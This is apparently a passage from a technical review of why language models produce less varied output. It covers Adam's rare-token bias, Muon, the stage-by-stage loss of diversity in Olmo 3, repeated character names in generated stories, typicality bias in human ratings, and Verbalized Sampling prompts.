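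Adam keeps two running averages for each weight w, one of its gradient g and one of g². Apart from a correction that matters early in training, the update is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η·m / (√v + ε).

Adam divides the average recent gradient by its typical recent size and multiplies the result by the learning rate η. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The setting β₂ controls how quickly older gradients lose influence on v, which averages over roughly the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps, or 20 steps for β₂ = 0.95.

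When the rare token appears, its large gradient immediately increases v, so Adam divides the upward push by a large number. While the token is absent, v shrinks by up to 5% per step, so Adam divides the downward pushes by smaller and smaller numbers. For the token above, Kar's formulas give an upward move of about 4.5 learning rates and a total downward move of about 20. The last downward move before the token's next appearance is nearly 11 times the first, although the gradient is the same. The token's probability therefore falls until the upward and downward moves balance again, at about 22% of its true frequency.

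### The size of the bias

Kar describes the size of the bias with a single number,

κ = (1 − β₂) / (qB),

where q is the token's frequency and B is the number of tokens in a batch. This is the average number of steps between appearances divided by the length of v's memory. Over a regular gap between appearances, √v shrinks by a factor of e^(κ/2), so the downward moves grow by that factor. On average they are (2/κ)(e^(κ/2) − 1) times as large, relative to the upward move, as under gradient descent. The probability has to fall by the same factor to restore the balance, so

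predicted frequency / true frequency = κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)).

With β₂ = 0.95 and a batch of 4,096 tokens, this gives:

| Token frequency (per million) | Steps between appearances | κ | Predicted share of true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 1 | 77% |
| 6.1 | 40 | 2 | 58% |
| 2.4 | 100 | 5 | 22% |
| 1.2 | 200 | 10 | 3% |

A lower learning rate shrinks the upward and downward moves equally, so training still reaches the same wrong value, only more slowly.

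The derivation makes strong assumptions. It uses a unigram model, which learns how often each token occurs but ignores context, and RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average of gradients, m. It also assumes that the token appears at equal intervals, that its probability hardly changes between appearances, and that ε is zero.

Kar tested several of these assumptions in simulations. Restoring m changed the result by at most about 6%, but random arrivals mattered much more. The formula remained roughly right for κ below 1, but around κ = 5, in a simulation with 5,000 tokens and β₂ = 0.99, tokens received about 3% of their true frequency instead of the predicted 22%. The total downward push grows faster than the length of the gap, so a few very long gaps have a large effect. The 3% in the table's last row is therefore probably too optimistic for real text, where rare words arrive irregularly.

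Kar then trained a small language model on artificial text with known next-token probabilities. The vocabulary had 4,096 tokens, half of which never occurred, and the batch size was 256. Two of the optimisers are variants of Adam whose designs should avoid the bias. AMSGrad divides by the largest v so far, and Coupled Adam shares one v across the whole vocabulary. The second column below is a geometric mean over tokens expected to occur less than once in 20 batches.

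| Optimiser | Rare tokens: predicted share of true frequency | KL divergence from the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 80% | 0.094 |
| Coupled Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 84% | 0.124 |
| AMSGrad, β₂ = 0.95 | 87% | 0.124 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | 94% | 0.159 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 7% | 0.228 |

SGD has no bias at its equilibrium, so its shortfall comes from unfinished training. Raising β₂ to 0.999 nearly removed Adam's rare-token bias, but about half of its extra KL divergence compared with SGD remained. The bias is therefore unlikely to be the only reason Adam fits worse.

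### Batch sizes in practice

The bias should be negligible for almost all tokens in large-scale pre-training. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) uses batches of about a million tokens and β₂ = 0.98. With these settings, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than about one in 52 million. In a 50,000-word vocabulary that followed Zipf's law exactly, even the rarest word would have a κ of about 0.01.

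With β₂ = 0.95 and a batch of 4,096 tokens, about 43,000 of those 50,000 words would have a κ above 1. These words make up 17% of the text, but by Kar's formula, their share of the model's output would fall to about 8%. This could matter in fine-tuning, which often uses small batches, but fine-tuning runs are usually short and use low learning rates, so they may end long before the probabilities reach their new equilibrium. Kar's simulations ran for 20,000 to 400,000 steps. Kar acknowledges that it is still an open question whether the bias is measurable in large language models and whether it makes them use fewer rare words.

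Kar suggests several simple ways to reduce it: larger batches, a higher β₂, AMSGrad, Coupled Adam, or plain SGD for the weights that set each token's baseline logit.

### Muon's more even updates

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on whole matrices of weights instead of rescaling each weight separately. The gradient of a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits it into a sum,

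G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term links an input direction v to an output direction u, with a strength given by its singular value s. Muon replaces every non-zero s with 1, so each direction gets an equally large update. In practice, Muon applies a fast approximation of this step to a running average of gradients.

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) connects this to how transformers store facts. A term in the sum can link "The United Nations headquarters is located in" to "New York City". Facts that appear often in the data have larger singular values. If a common fact has a singular value of 100 and a rare one has a value of 1, gradient descent strengthens the common fact 100 times as much in that step, whereas Muon strengthens both equally.

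Adam evens out the updates to individual weights, but this doesn't always even out learning across facts. It treats common and rare facts equally when each fact has its own weights, but its updates can become uneven when facts share weights. Wang and colleagues prove this for a one-layer model with two groups of facts, one common and one rare. Muon learned all facts almost equally well however the model represented them, while Adam did so only for some representations.

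Muon's advantage may be temporary. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) analysed an idealised Muon in a simple linear model. Gradient descent learned the strongest patterns in the data first, while the idealised Muon learned all patterns at the same speed until it had fully learned each one. Both methods eventually reached the same solution. Early gains could still help language models, because a rare fact may appear only a few times before training ends.

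### Experiments with Muon

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. A few people appeared very often in the training data and most appeared rarely. The model learned the common people almost perfectly whether it was trained with Muon, Adam or SGD. For rare people, Muon was clearly more accurate than Adam, and Adam was more accurate than SGD. Most of Muon's benefit came from using it on the parts of the network thought to store facts. Using it only on the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which helped little.

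Vasudeva and colleagues trained small transformers on TinyStories, a set of short, simple stories, and measured accuracy on common and rare tokens in unseen stories. Muon's accuracy improved faster than Adam's and SGD's on both groups, so its gain on rare tokens did not come with a loss on common ones. But on MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, Adam did slightly better than Muon on the hardest group of examples.

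Muon's lead also disappeared in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), which trained a diffusion model on text. Muon was ahead for roughly the first 6,000 steps but finished level with AdamW, a common version of Adam that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The comparison covered all text, not rare tokens in particular.

In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (October 2026), Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues again used GPT-2 and WikiText-103, tracking the loss on the rarest 5% of tokens separately from the rest. The loss on rare tokens rose throughout the experiment with SGD, but with AdamW and Muon it rose at first and then fell. By step 2,000, the model trained with Muon fitted rare tokens better than a fully pre-trained GPT-2 did, but fitted common tokens worse.

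This trade-off is relative to the pre-trained model, not to AdamW, since Muon also reduced the loss on common tokens faster than AdamW did. Lezane and colleagues suggest that further training might recover the performance on common tokens. Memorisation could explain part of the result on rare tokens, because the losses were measured on training text. By step 2,000 the model had processed about a billion tokens from a collection of only about 100 million words.

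Lezane and colleagues also derived upper bounds on how long training can favour the majority before it starts to respond to a minority. If the minority's weight in the loss falls to a tenth of its value, the bound grows a hundredfold for gradient descent but only tenfold for idealised versions of Adam and Muon. Because these are upper bounds, they don't prove that Adam or Muon is faster on every problem.

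More even learning also has a drawback. Gradient descent tends to find simple solutions first and add complexity in stages. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports that Muon loses this tendency, has difficulty finding structure shared between tasks and may fit misleading patterns. Vasudeva and colleagues found the opposite with coloured digits, where Muon learned the shapes faster even though colour matched the digit in 99% of training images. The two results may be compatible, because learning all patterns evenly helps when the strongest one is misleading but can hurt when the weak ones are noise.

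Muon also may not remove the bias that Kar describes, because developers usually apply it only to the hidden layers and train the output layer, where the bias arises, with Adam.

### From rare tokens to varied output

These language experiments measured loss, accuracy or token probabilities, not the diversity or novelty of generated text. The nearest evidence comes from images. *Speedrunning ImageNet Diffusion* (2025) reports recall, which estimates how much of the variety in real images a model's output covers. Recall was 0.563 with Adam and 0.506 with Muon. But the Muon run failed overall, and its error score for image quality and realism was 48.7, compared with 4.1 for Adam. It is therefore weak evidence of how a successful Muon run would affect variety.

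It would therefore be premature to recommend an optimiser as a way to make models more creative. A better fit to rare tokens should bring a model closer to the variety of its training data, but there is no reason to expect output more varied than the data. A better fit is also not the same as novelty. For example, a model that learns to recall the employer of a rarely mentioned person becomes more accurate by reproducing its training data more faithfully.

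Better probabilities for rare tokens may not change the text a model generates, because many systems discard low-probability tokens when sampling, and post-training can shift the probabilities again. A direct test would train the same model with different optimisers to the same overall loss, then compare the outputs for frequency of rare words, variety and quality.

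## Where Olmo 3 loses diversity during training

To find the training stage at which a model's output becomes less varied, researchers need a copy of the model from the end of each stage and the data used to train it. Most developers publish neither, but the Allen Institute for AI has published both for Olmo 3. This allowed Karouzos and colleagues to trace the loss of diversity in more detail than any other available study. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including maths, programming, summaries and short stories. For each prompt, they generated 16 answers and measured how much these differed from one another.

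### Three training routes

All versions of Olmo 3 start from one base model. On the Think route, the model learns to reason at length before it answers. Supervised fine-tuning comes first and uses worked answers from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The model then goes through preference tuning with DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

The Instruct route has the same three stages but produces a model that answers directly. Its fine-tuning examples leave out the reasoning and come from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. It starts from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model.

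RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning to the base model, skipping the other two stages. Its six versions differ in their rewards (for maths, code, following instructions or a mixture) and in how long they were trained.

The main measure of diversity is the average embedding distance between answers after removing any reasoning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

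| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for Instruct is the change from the base model, but fine-tuning started from a Think model that had only 38% of the base model's diversity left. Fine-tuning on the Instruct data raised this to 62%, with increases on 13 of the 15 tasks.

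RL-Zero kept nearly all of the variety, but in most cases it improved the answers very little. On the GSM8K word problems, the base model solved 56% at the first attempt and the RL-Zero versions solved between 50% and 61%. The final Instruct model solved 80% and the final Think model solved 93%. So RL-Zero's variety figure in the table doesn't show that reinforcement learning can produce the usual gains in quality without the usual loss of variety.

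### Better stories, fewer kinds of story

Creative writing started with the most variety. Karouzos and colleagues used prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas, and had GPT-4.1 mini compare each model's stories with the base model's. The middle column below shows the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct stories there are among the 16.

| Version | Effective number of stories | Wins against the base model |
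|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after preference tuning | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero, six versions | 6.7–7.0 | 49–55% |

Most of the loss in diversity and most of the gain in quality happened during supervised fine-tuning, so none of these versions writes good stories that are as varied as the base model's.

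The trade-off may be less severe than it looks. Some of the base model's variety probably comes from stories that go off topic or become incoherent. Also, two models that each beat a weak opponent 97% of the time could still differ a lot in quality, so the win rates in the table don't rule out further improvement in the later stages.

### Variety among wrong answers

Diversity can fall because a model has improved. If a model gives 16 different wrong answers to a maths problem and then learns the right one, its answers become less varied. Karouzos and colleagues therefore used six tasks with checkable answers and measured the distance between all the answers, then between only the correct ones.

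On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the distance between all answers fell from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in the final Instruct model, a drop of 0.318. Between correct answers it fell by only 0.032, from 0.123 to 0.091, so about nine-tenths of the lost variety came from wrong programs. By contrast, on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things like format, 83.4% of the loss remained when only correct answers were counted. For maths, between 57% and 64% remained.

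For MBPP, another set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues report a share of 38%, but the average distances in their results imply 62% for the final Instruct model and 65% for the final Think model. All of these shares are also rough because the figure for correct answers covers only problems that a model solved at least twice in 16 attempts. The base model solved fewer problems, and presumably easier ones, so the models aren't compared on the same problems.

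The overall measure can hide a loss of diversity among correct answers, as it does for the RL-Zero version with extra training on code. This model solved about two-thirds of HumanEval, and its answers were slightly more varied overall than the base model's, at 0.439. But the distance between its correct programs was only 0.071, less than for the base model.

Summaries have no correct answer, but preference tuning may also have made them less diverse by removing bad ones. On the Instruct route, it cut the diversity of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles by two-thirds, while the share that the judge model preferred to a reference summary rose from 20% to 95%. The results were similar for XSum, another set of news summaries. These two tasks account for more than a quarter of the average loss from preference tuning on this route, so part of the 23 points may reflect the removal of bad summaries.

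When a model's correct answers become less varied, taking the most common answer from many samples improves accuracy less. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49% at the first attempt, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Voting over 16 samples raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

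### Data or objective

Long reasoning might itself push a model towards the same answer every time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the Think models skip their reasoning. On most tasks, diversity barely changed while accuracy fell, including by 18 points on GSM8K. They conclude that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights, not in the reasoning format. Summarisation was an exception, as the distance between summaries roughly doubled, but the summaries became much worse.

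They attribute the different paths of Think and Instruct mainly to the composition of the training data. The best evidence is that supervised fine-tuning lowered diversity with the Think data and raised it with the Instruct data. Both used the same training method, so the method can't explain the difference by itself. This also fits Skobelev and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's diversity towards that of its training data. Answers from two related teacher models probably have little variety.

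This test can't isolate the cause, though, because the two fine-tuning runs had different starting points, and retraining a narrowed model on almost any new data might restore some variety. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge this. The datasets also differ in several ways, including how many sources they have and whether they contain reasoning or examples in which the model calls outside software. A better experiment would fine-tune the same base model on each dataset, then change only the number of teachers. It would also need other model families and sizes, since all 13 versions here are 7-billion-parameter Olmo models.

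Karouzos and colleagues say that data composition determines when and how sharply diversity falls, "but not the floor itself", because the two routes finish at similar levels. They suggest that raising the floor would take a change of algorithm. I am also cautious about this, because both routes include the Think fine-tuning stage and so aren't independent evidence of a common floor.

Preference tuning could narrow output by itself. Its reward sharpens the distribution, human raters may favour familiar text, and there are theoretical reasons to expect reinforcement learning to concentrate output on a few answers. Preference tuning lowered Think's diversity by only 4 points, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect this is because little diversity was left by then.

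In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) compared how often 24 features of style, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", appear in 1,000 outputs from each of 13 models and in large collections of mostly human text. On average, headings were about 169 times as common in the models' output, while semicolons were only 3% as common. Larger models did not clearly do better or worse, so Mahapatra infers that training objectives matter more than model size. The study does not compare the effect of objectives with that of data.

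This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the models also differ in their data. The human baseline is also a poor match, because the prompts all asked for essays on subjects such as remote work and climate change, while the human text was of every kind. People writing such essays would presumably also use more headings than people writing fiction or forum posts. Mahapatra treats this mismatch as one of the main causes of the result.

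Mahapatra also compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence that post-training is harmless, because the comparison used only 24 features that vary enormously and could miss a large effect. The average overuse of these features rose in three of the four pairs, and in a small Olmo model it rose from 8 to 105 times the baseline. These frequencies also don't measure how much one answer differs from another.

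Mahapatra tested the objective more directly by training four models with 410 million parameters from scratch. The training loss included a bonus for spreading probability over more tokens, and the models differed only in the size of that bonus. With the largest bonus, the share of four-word sequences that were distinct rose from 0.28 to 0.80. But perplexity rose from 48 to 787, meaning the model was about as uncertain of each token in real text as if it were choosing among 787 equally likely ones. Mahapatra considers the largest bonus the best setting, but there is no rating of the text itself, so the extra variety could be mostly noise.

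The experiment shows that changing the objective can alter variety when the data stay fixed. Together with the Olmo 3 results, it suggests that both data and objective affect variety, but nobody has yet varied the two separately in one experiment, so it is unclear how much of the loss each causes.

### Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) looked for the source of one repetitive pattern. They asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, with no further instructions, and collected 20,000 stories. Just over half contained the word "lighthouse", and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. At least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "Elias", "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

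Olmo 3's public data made it possible to search for the origin of these words. They were not especially common in novels or in the pre-training data. Fiction in the post-training data contained more of them, but still far fewer than the models' own stories:

| Source | "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 |
| Fiction in pre-training data | 4.0 |
| Fiction in post-training data | 52.7 |
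| Stories by the four models | 2,428 |

About 3.9% of the stories in the post-training data (3,053 of 78,958) contained at least one of the 11 words. This overcounts lighthouse stories, because the list includes ordinary words such as "baker" and "mayor". The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference tuning data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

Hamilton and Mimno found documents that could have taught the model these words, but they didn't retrain the model without those documents to see whether the pattern disappeared. They also conclude that word frequency in the data can't explain why these words dominate. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) therefore go too far in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* when they describe this work as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents.

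Something must therefore have amplified the pattern, and preference tuning is a plausible cause. If stories with these words made up 3.9% of a model's output before preference tuning, the formula for the ideal result with β = 0.1 implies that a reward advantage of just over half a point would raise their share to 88%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the reward that such stories receive. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each preference pair, so we can't tell from their figures whether lighthouse stories tended to beat the alternatives.

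They guess that training steers models away from risky material. Many of the other stories in the post-training data contain adult content or copyrighted characters, while a gentle tale about a lighthouse keeper contains neither. They leave this to future work.

Work by Mozo Quesada and colleagues suggests that removing the familiar names would not be enough. They generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages and tried several ways to reduce repeated character names. When they gave the models a list of banned names, the models overused other names instead. The data may determine which name a model uses most, while something else about the model makes it settle on a few names.

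### Measures that disagree

Whether Olmo 3 became less varied also depends on the measure. On the story prompts, embedding distance fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final Think model, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The wording measure divides the number of distinct word sequences by the number expected by chance. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as varied vocabulary expressing much the same meaning. But the wording measure also penalises repetition within a single story, which base models are prone to, so part of the rise may come from the final model repeating itself less. On GSM8K, both measures fell.

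Their third measure uses a separate model to judge whether the statements in two outputs agree or contradict each other. A value above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreement. On the story prompts, the value fell only slightly, from 1.16 to 1.12. The stories still differed in what happened, even though their embeddings had moved closer together.

Embedding similarity is an imperfect measure of how similar answers seem to readers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with ratings of meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches the answers sentence by sentence. The correlation between embedding similarity and ratings of form, such as layout and sentence construction, was only 0.14 and not statistically significant.

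Qiu and colleagues then compared answers from 18 models using 25 measures. They scaled each measure so that 1 means two models' answers are as similar as two answers from the same model, and 0 means they are as different as randomly chosen answers to any of the prompts. The models' answers were often similar in meaning but written differently, scoring 0.91 for embeddings, 0.34 for shared wording and 0.10 for closing phrases such as offers of further help.

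The trend over time also depends on the measure. Between 2024 and 2026, embeddings of answers from different models became 10% closer, but the distance between them in sentence-by-sentence matching grew by about 10%. Each model's own answers became more alike on most measures. Users may therefore get less variety than before when they ask one model the same question repeatedly, but more variety in wording and detail when they ask several models.

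Qiu and colleagues also followed Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through post-training. The embedding distance between the two fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference tuning and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. But over the same stages, they became less alike in their use of headings and in how they opened and closed their answers. These results compare the two models with each other and don't measure the variety within each one.

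In 2025, Jiang and colleagues argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because many answers to the same prompt had an embedding similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that between 20% and 32% of answer pairs passed this threshold even when the two answers expressed different ideas, because answers to the same prompt share a subject and often a format. Pairs in the original study passed two to three times as often as this baseline, so some convergence remained.

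Schaeffer and colleagues also show how much a simple count can depend on what is included. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and about 80% compared time to a river. Some answers offered several metaphors. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 when the researchers counted every metaphor, but 1.9 when they kept only answers with a single metaphor.

The Olmo 3 tracing partly avoids the baseline problem because it compares versions of a model on the same prompts. It shows that post-training removed variety relative to the base model. Without a comparison group of human writers, it doesn't show whether 2.6 effective stories out of 16 is more or less than 16 people would produce from the same prompt.

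## Typicality bias in human ratings, and prompting for a distribution

If one kind of answer consistently earns slightly more reward, preference tuning can make it a large share of a model's output. The people who rate answers may create such an advantage by preferring familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference typicality bias and argue that it is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper in 2026.

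The argument starts from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and they often judge statements truer when they are easy to process. They also examine information less critically when it fits their expectations. If raters have the same habits when they rate answers, they will prefer a familiar answer to an equally good but unusual one more than half the time.

### How a taste for familiar text sharpens output

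Zhang and colleagues write the reward for answer y to prompt x as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x),

leaving aside a noise term that later cancels. Here r_true is the answer's real value, and log π_ref is its log-probability under the base model, which serves as a measure of familiarity. The number α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Inserting this reward into the formula for the ideal result of preference tuning, where β is the strength of the KL penalty, gives

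π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_true(x,y)/β) · exp((α/β) log π_ref(y|x)).

The last factor is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β, so

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x,y)/β).

If α is zero, the exponent is 1 and equally good answers keep their starting proportions. If α is positive, the exponent is above 1, which has the same effect on equally good answers as lowering the temperature for whole answers to β/(α + β).

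Suppose a question has three equally good one-word answers, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With α = 0.57, the results are:

| Model | Exponent | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.63 |
| Tuned, β = 1 | 1.57 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 2.26 |
| Tuned, β = 0.1 | 6.7 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 1.07 |

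The effect is stronger when there is one stock answer and many rare ones. Suppose a base model produces one stock joke 10% of the time and each of 900 equally good jokes 0.1% of the time. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the stock joke's share rises to 92%.

The derivation simplifies how developers train models. They usually start preference tuning from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so the KL penalty measures divergence from that model, not the base model. The tuned model would still lean towards text that is probable under the base model, but the result would no longer be a simple power of one distribution.

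### The evidence from HelpSteer

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether familiarity predicted which answer raters found more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When one answer was one standard deviation more familiar than the other, raters found it more helpful about 59% of the time. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

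They also tested five smaller base models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence because the comparison doesn't hold quality constant, and the judgements in one of the datasets came from GPT-4 instead of people.

Equally correct answers in the HelpSteer pairs can still differ in quality. One may be clearer, better organised or more complete, and a base model may also give clear prose a higher probability than muddled prose. Raters would then choose the more probable answer because it is better, and the estimate of α would partly reflect that difference in quality. Tuning on these ratings could still narrow the output, but some of the narrowing would be an improvement. A stricter test would also match the pairs on clarity, completeness and length.

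Another problem is that the estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. These can rank answers differently. For example, a 20-token answer that averages −2 per token has a total of −40, and a 200-token answer that averages −1 has a total of −200, so the longer answer is more familiar by the average but far less familiar by the total.

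If all answers are 200 tokens long, an α of 0.57 for the average is equivalent to 0.57/200, or about 0.003, for the total. With β = 0.1, this reduces the exponent from 6.7 to about 1.03, so the large exponents in the table apply only to very short answers. The bias could still matter, because a lead of one standard deviation in average familiarity adds about 0.35 points of reward, enough to multiply an answer's relative probability by 33 at this β. The loss of variety therefore depends on how much the answers differ in average familiarity.

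The HelpSteer result is therefore good evidence that raters favour text with predictable wording, but not that this preference is the main cause of mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues did not remove the bias from a preference dataset and retrain a model on the corrected data. Biased ratings also can't explain a loss of variety before preference tuning, such as Olmo 3's during supervised fine-tuning.

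### Models as judges

Developers often use models instead of people to judge answers, so a bias towards familiar text could also come from the model judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through post-training. Each version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

Post-training made the stories more predictable. Measured with the other family's base model, the average surprise per token was 7% to 9% lower for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr. But when judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten prompts, the data can't rule out growth of up to 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

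The wording of the question had a larger effect. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was more creative, every trained judge failed a basic check that both base models passed. One Zephyr judge preferred a story with its words shuffled to the original 87% of the time. The experiment didn't include human raters, so it neither supports nor contradicts the HelpSteer result.

### Verbalized Sampling

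If tuning has made one answer dominate, a different prompt might bring back the others. A model asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee may always return the same one, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. In Verbalized Sampling, the user instead asks for several jokes, usually five, along with the probability of each.

Zhang and colleagues reason that the most likely reply to a request for one joke is the most likely joke, while the most likely reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set of jokes with sensible probabilities. Software could then pick a joke at random using the stated probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* proves that this procedure can reproduce the base model's distribution if the probabilities are accurate. The proof shows that a reply with accurate probabilities is possible, but not that a real model will produce one.

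The creative tests covered poems, stories and jokes. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues collected 30 texts, either through separate requests or in groups of five. They measured diversity as the average embedding distance between texts, expressed as a percentage, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score quality. The table shows averages over nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes.

| Task | Diversity: separate requests | Diversity: plain list | Diversity: Verbalized Sampling | Quality: separate requests | Quality: Verbalized Sampling |
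|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 61.9 | 61.0 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59.3 | 56.5 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 84.0 | 82.8 |

Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of separate requests, with a small average loss of quality. For poems, a version that asked the model to reason first did better on both measures, with a diversity of 25.8 and a quality of 64.7. Results differed greatly between models. With the standard version, poem quality rose from 60.6 to 69.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but fell from 68.6 to 63.7 for GPT-4.1.

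Most of the gain did not require probabilities. Asking for a plain list of five texts provided 59% of the gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. This is probably because a model writing a list has its earlier answers in its context and can avoid repeating them, whereas separate requests are independent. The stated probabilities had no direct effect on the diversity scores, which counted all 30 texts equally.

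The paper's claim of a 25.7% improvement in human ratings matches the ratings of how diverse the poems were, not how good they were. People compared two texts by the same model and scored the difference from 1, very similar, to 4, very dissimilar:

| Task | Separate requests | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

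The texts for each task came from only one model, and raters agreed much less on poems than on stories or jokes. The percentage also means little by itself because the scale starts at 1 instead of 0.

The claim that Verbalized Sampling recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity matches the results for one model, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. Its base model had a diversity score of 22.5. After preference tuning, separate requests scored 5.3 and Verbalized Sampling scored about 15, which is two-thirds of 22.5. Verbalized Sampling therefore restored a little over half of the 17.2 points lost in tuning. The score is an average distance, so even a similar score wouldn't show that the tuned model produces the same kinds of text as the base model.

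The extra variety did not noticeably harm accuracy or safety. On factual questions, the model's top answer was right 33% of the time with Verbalized Sampling and 31% with direct requests. The models refused 97.5% of harmful requests with Verbalized Sampling and 98.2% without it.

### Matching frequencies or listing options

The probabilities are more useful for matching how often each answer occurs in the data. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states, then compared the results with how often each state appears as an answer in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents.

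| Method | GPT-4.1: KL divergence from web frequencies | Claude 4 Sonnet: KL divergence from web frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | 0.542 | 0.759 |
| Plain list | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 0.139 | 0.150 |

The plain lists named every state once, so they spread the states more evenly than the data did. The stated probabilities were much closer to the data. The test used one simple question, and the web collection was only a substitute for the models' undisclosed training data.

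A test with simulated conversations gave a similar result. The models played people deciding how much to donate to a charity, and Zhang and colleagues compared the models' donations with those of real participants. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions averaged 0.39 with direct requests, 0.29 with lists and 0.20 with one version of Verbalized Sampling.

For users who only want many good answers, the probabilities may add little. Zhang and colleagues also asked 40 questions with at least 20 valid answers each. Plain lists covered 64% of the valid answers and Verbalized Sampling covered 67%, compared with 10% for separate requests. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that asking for all the answers at once produced a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time. Their main measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores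 of the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total for that number of answers. Unlike average embedding distance, it does not rise when an answer is different but useless.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

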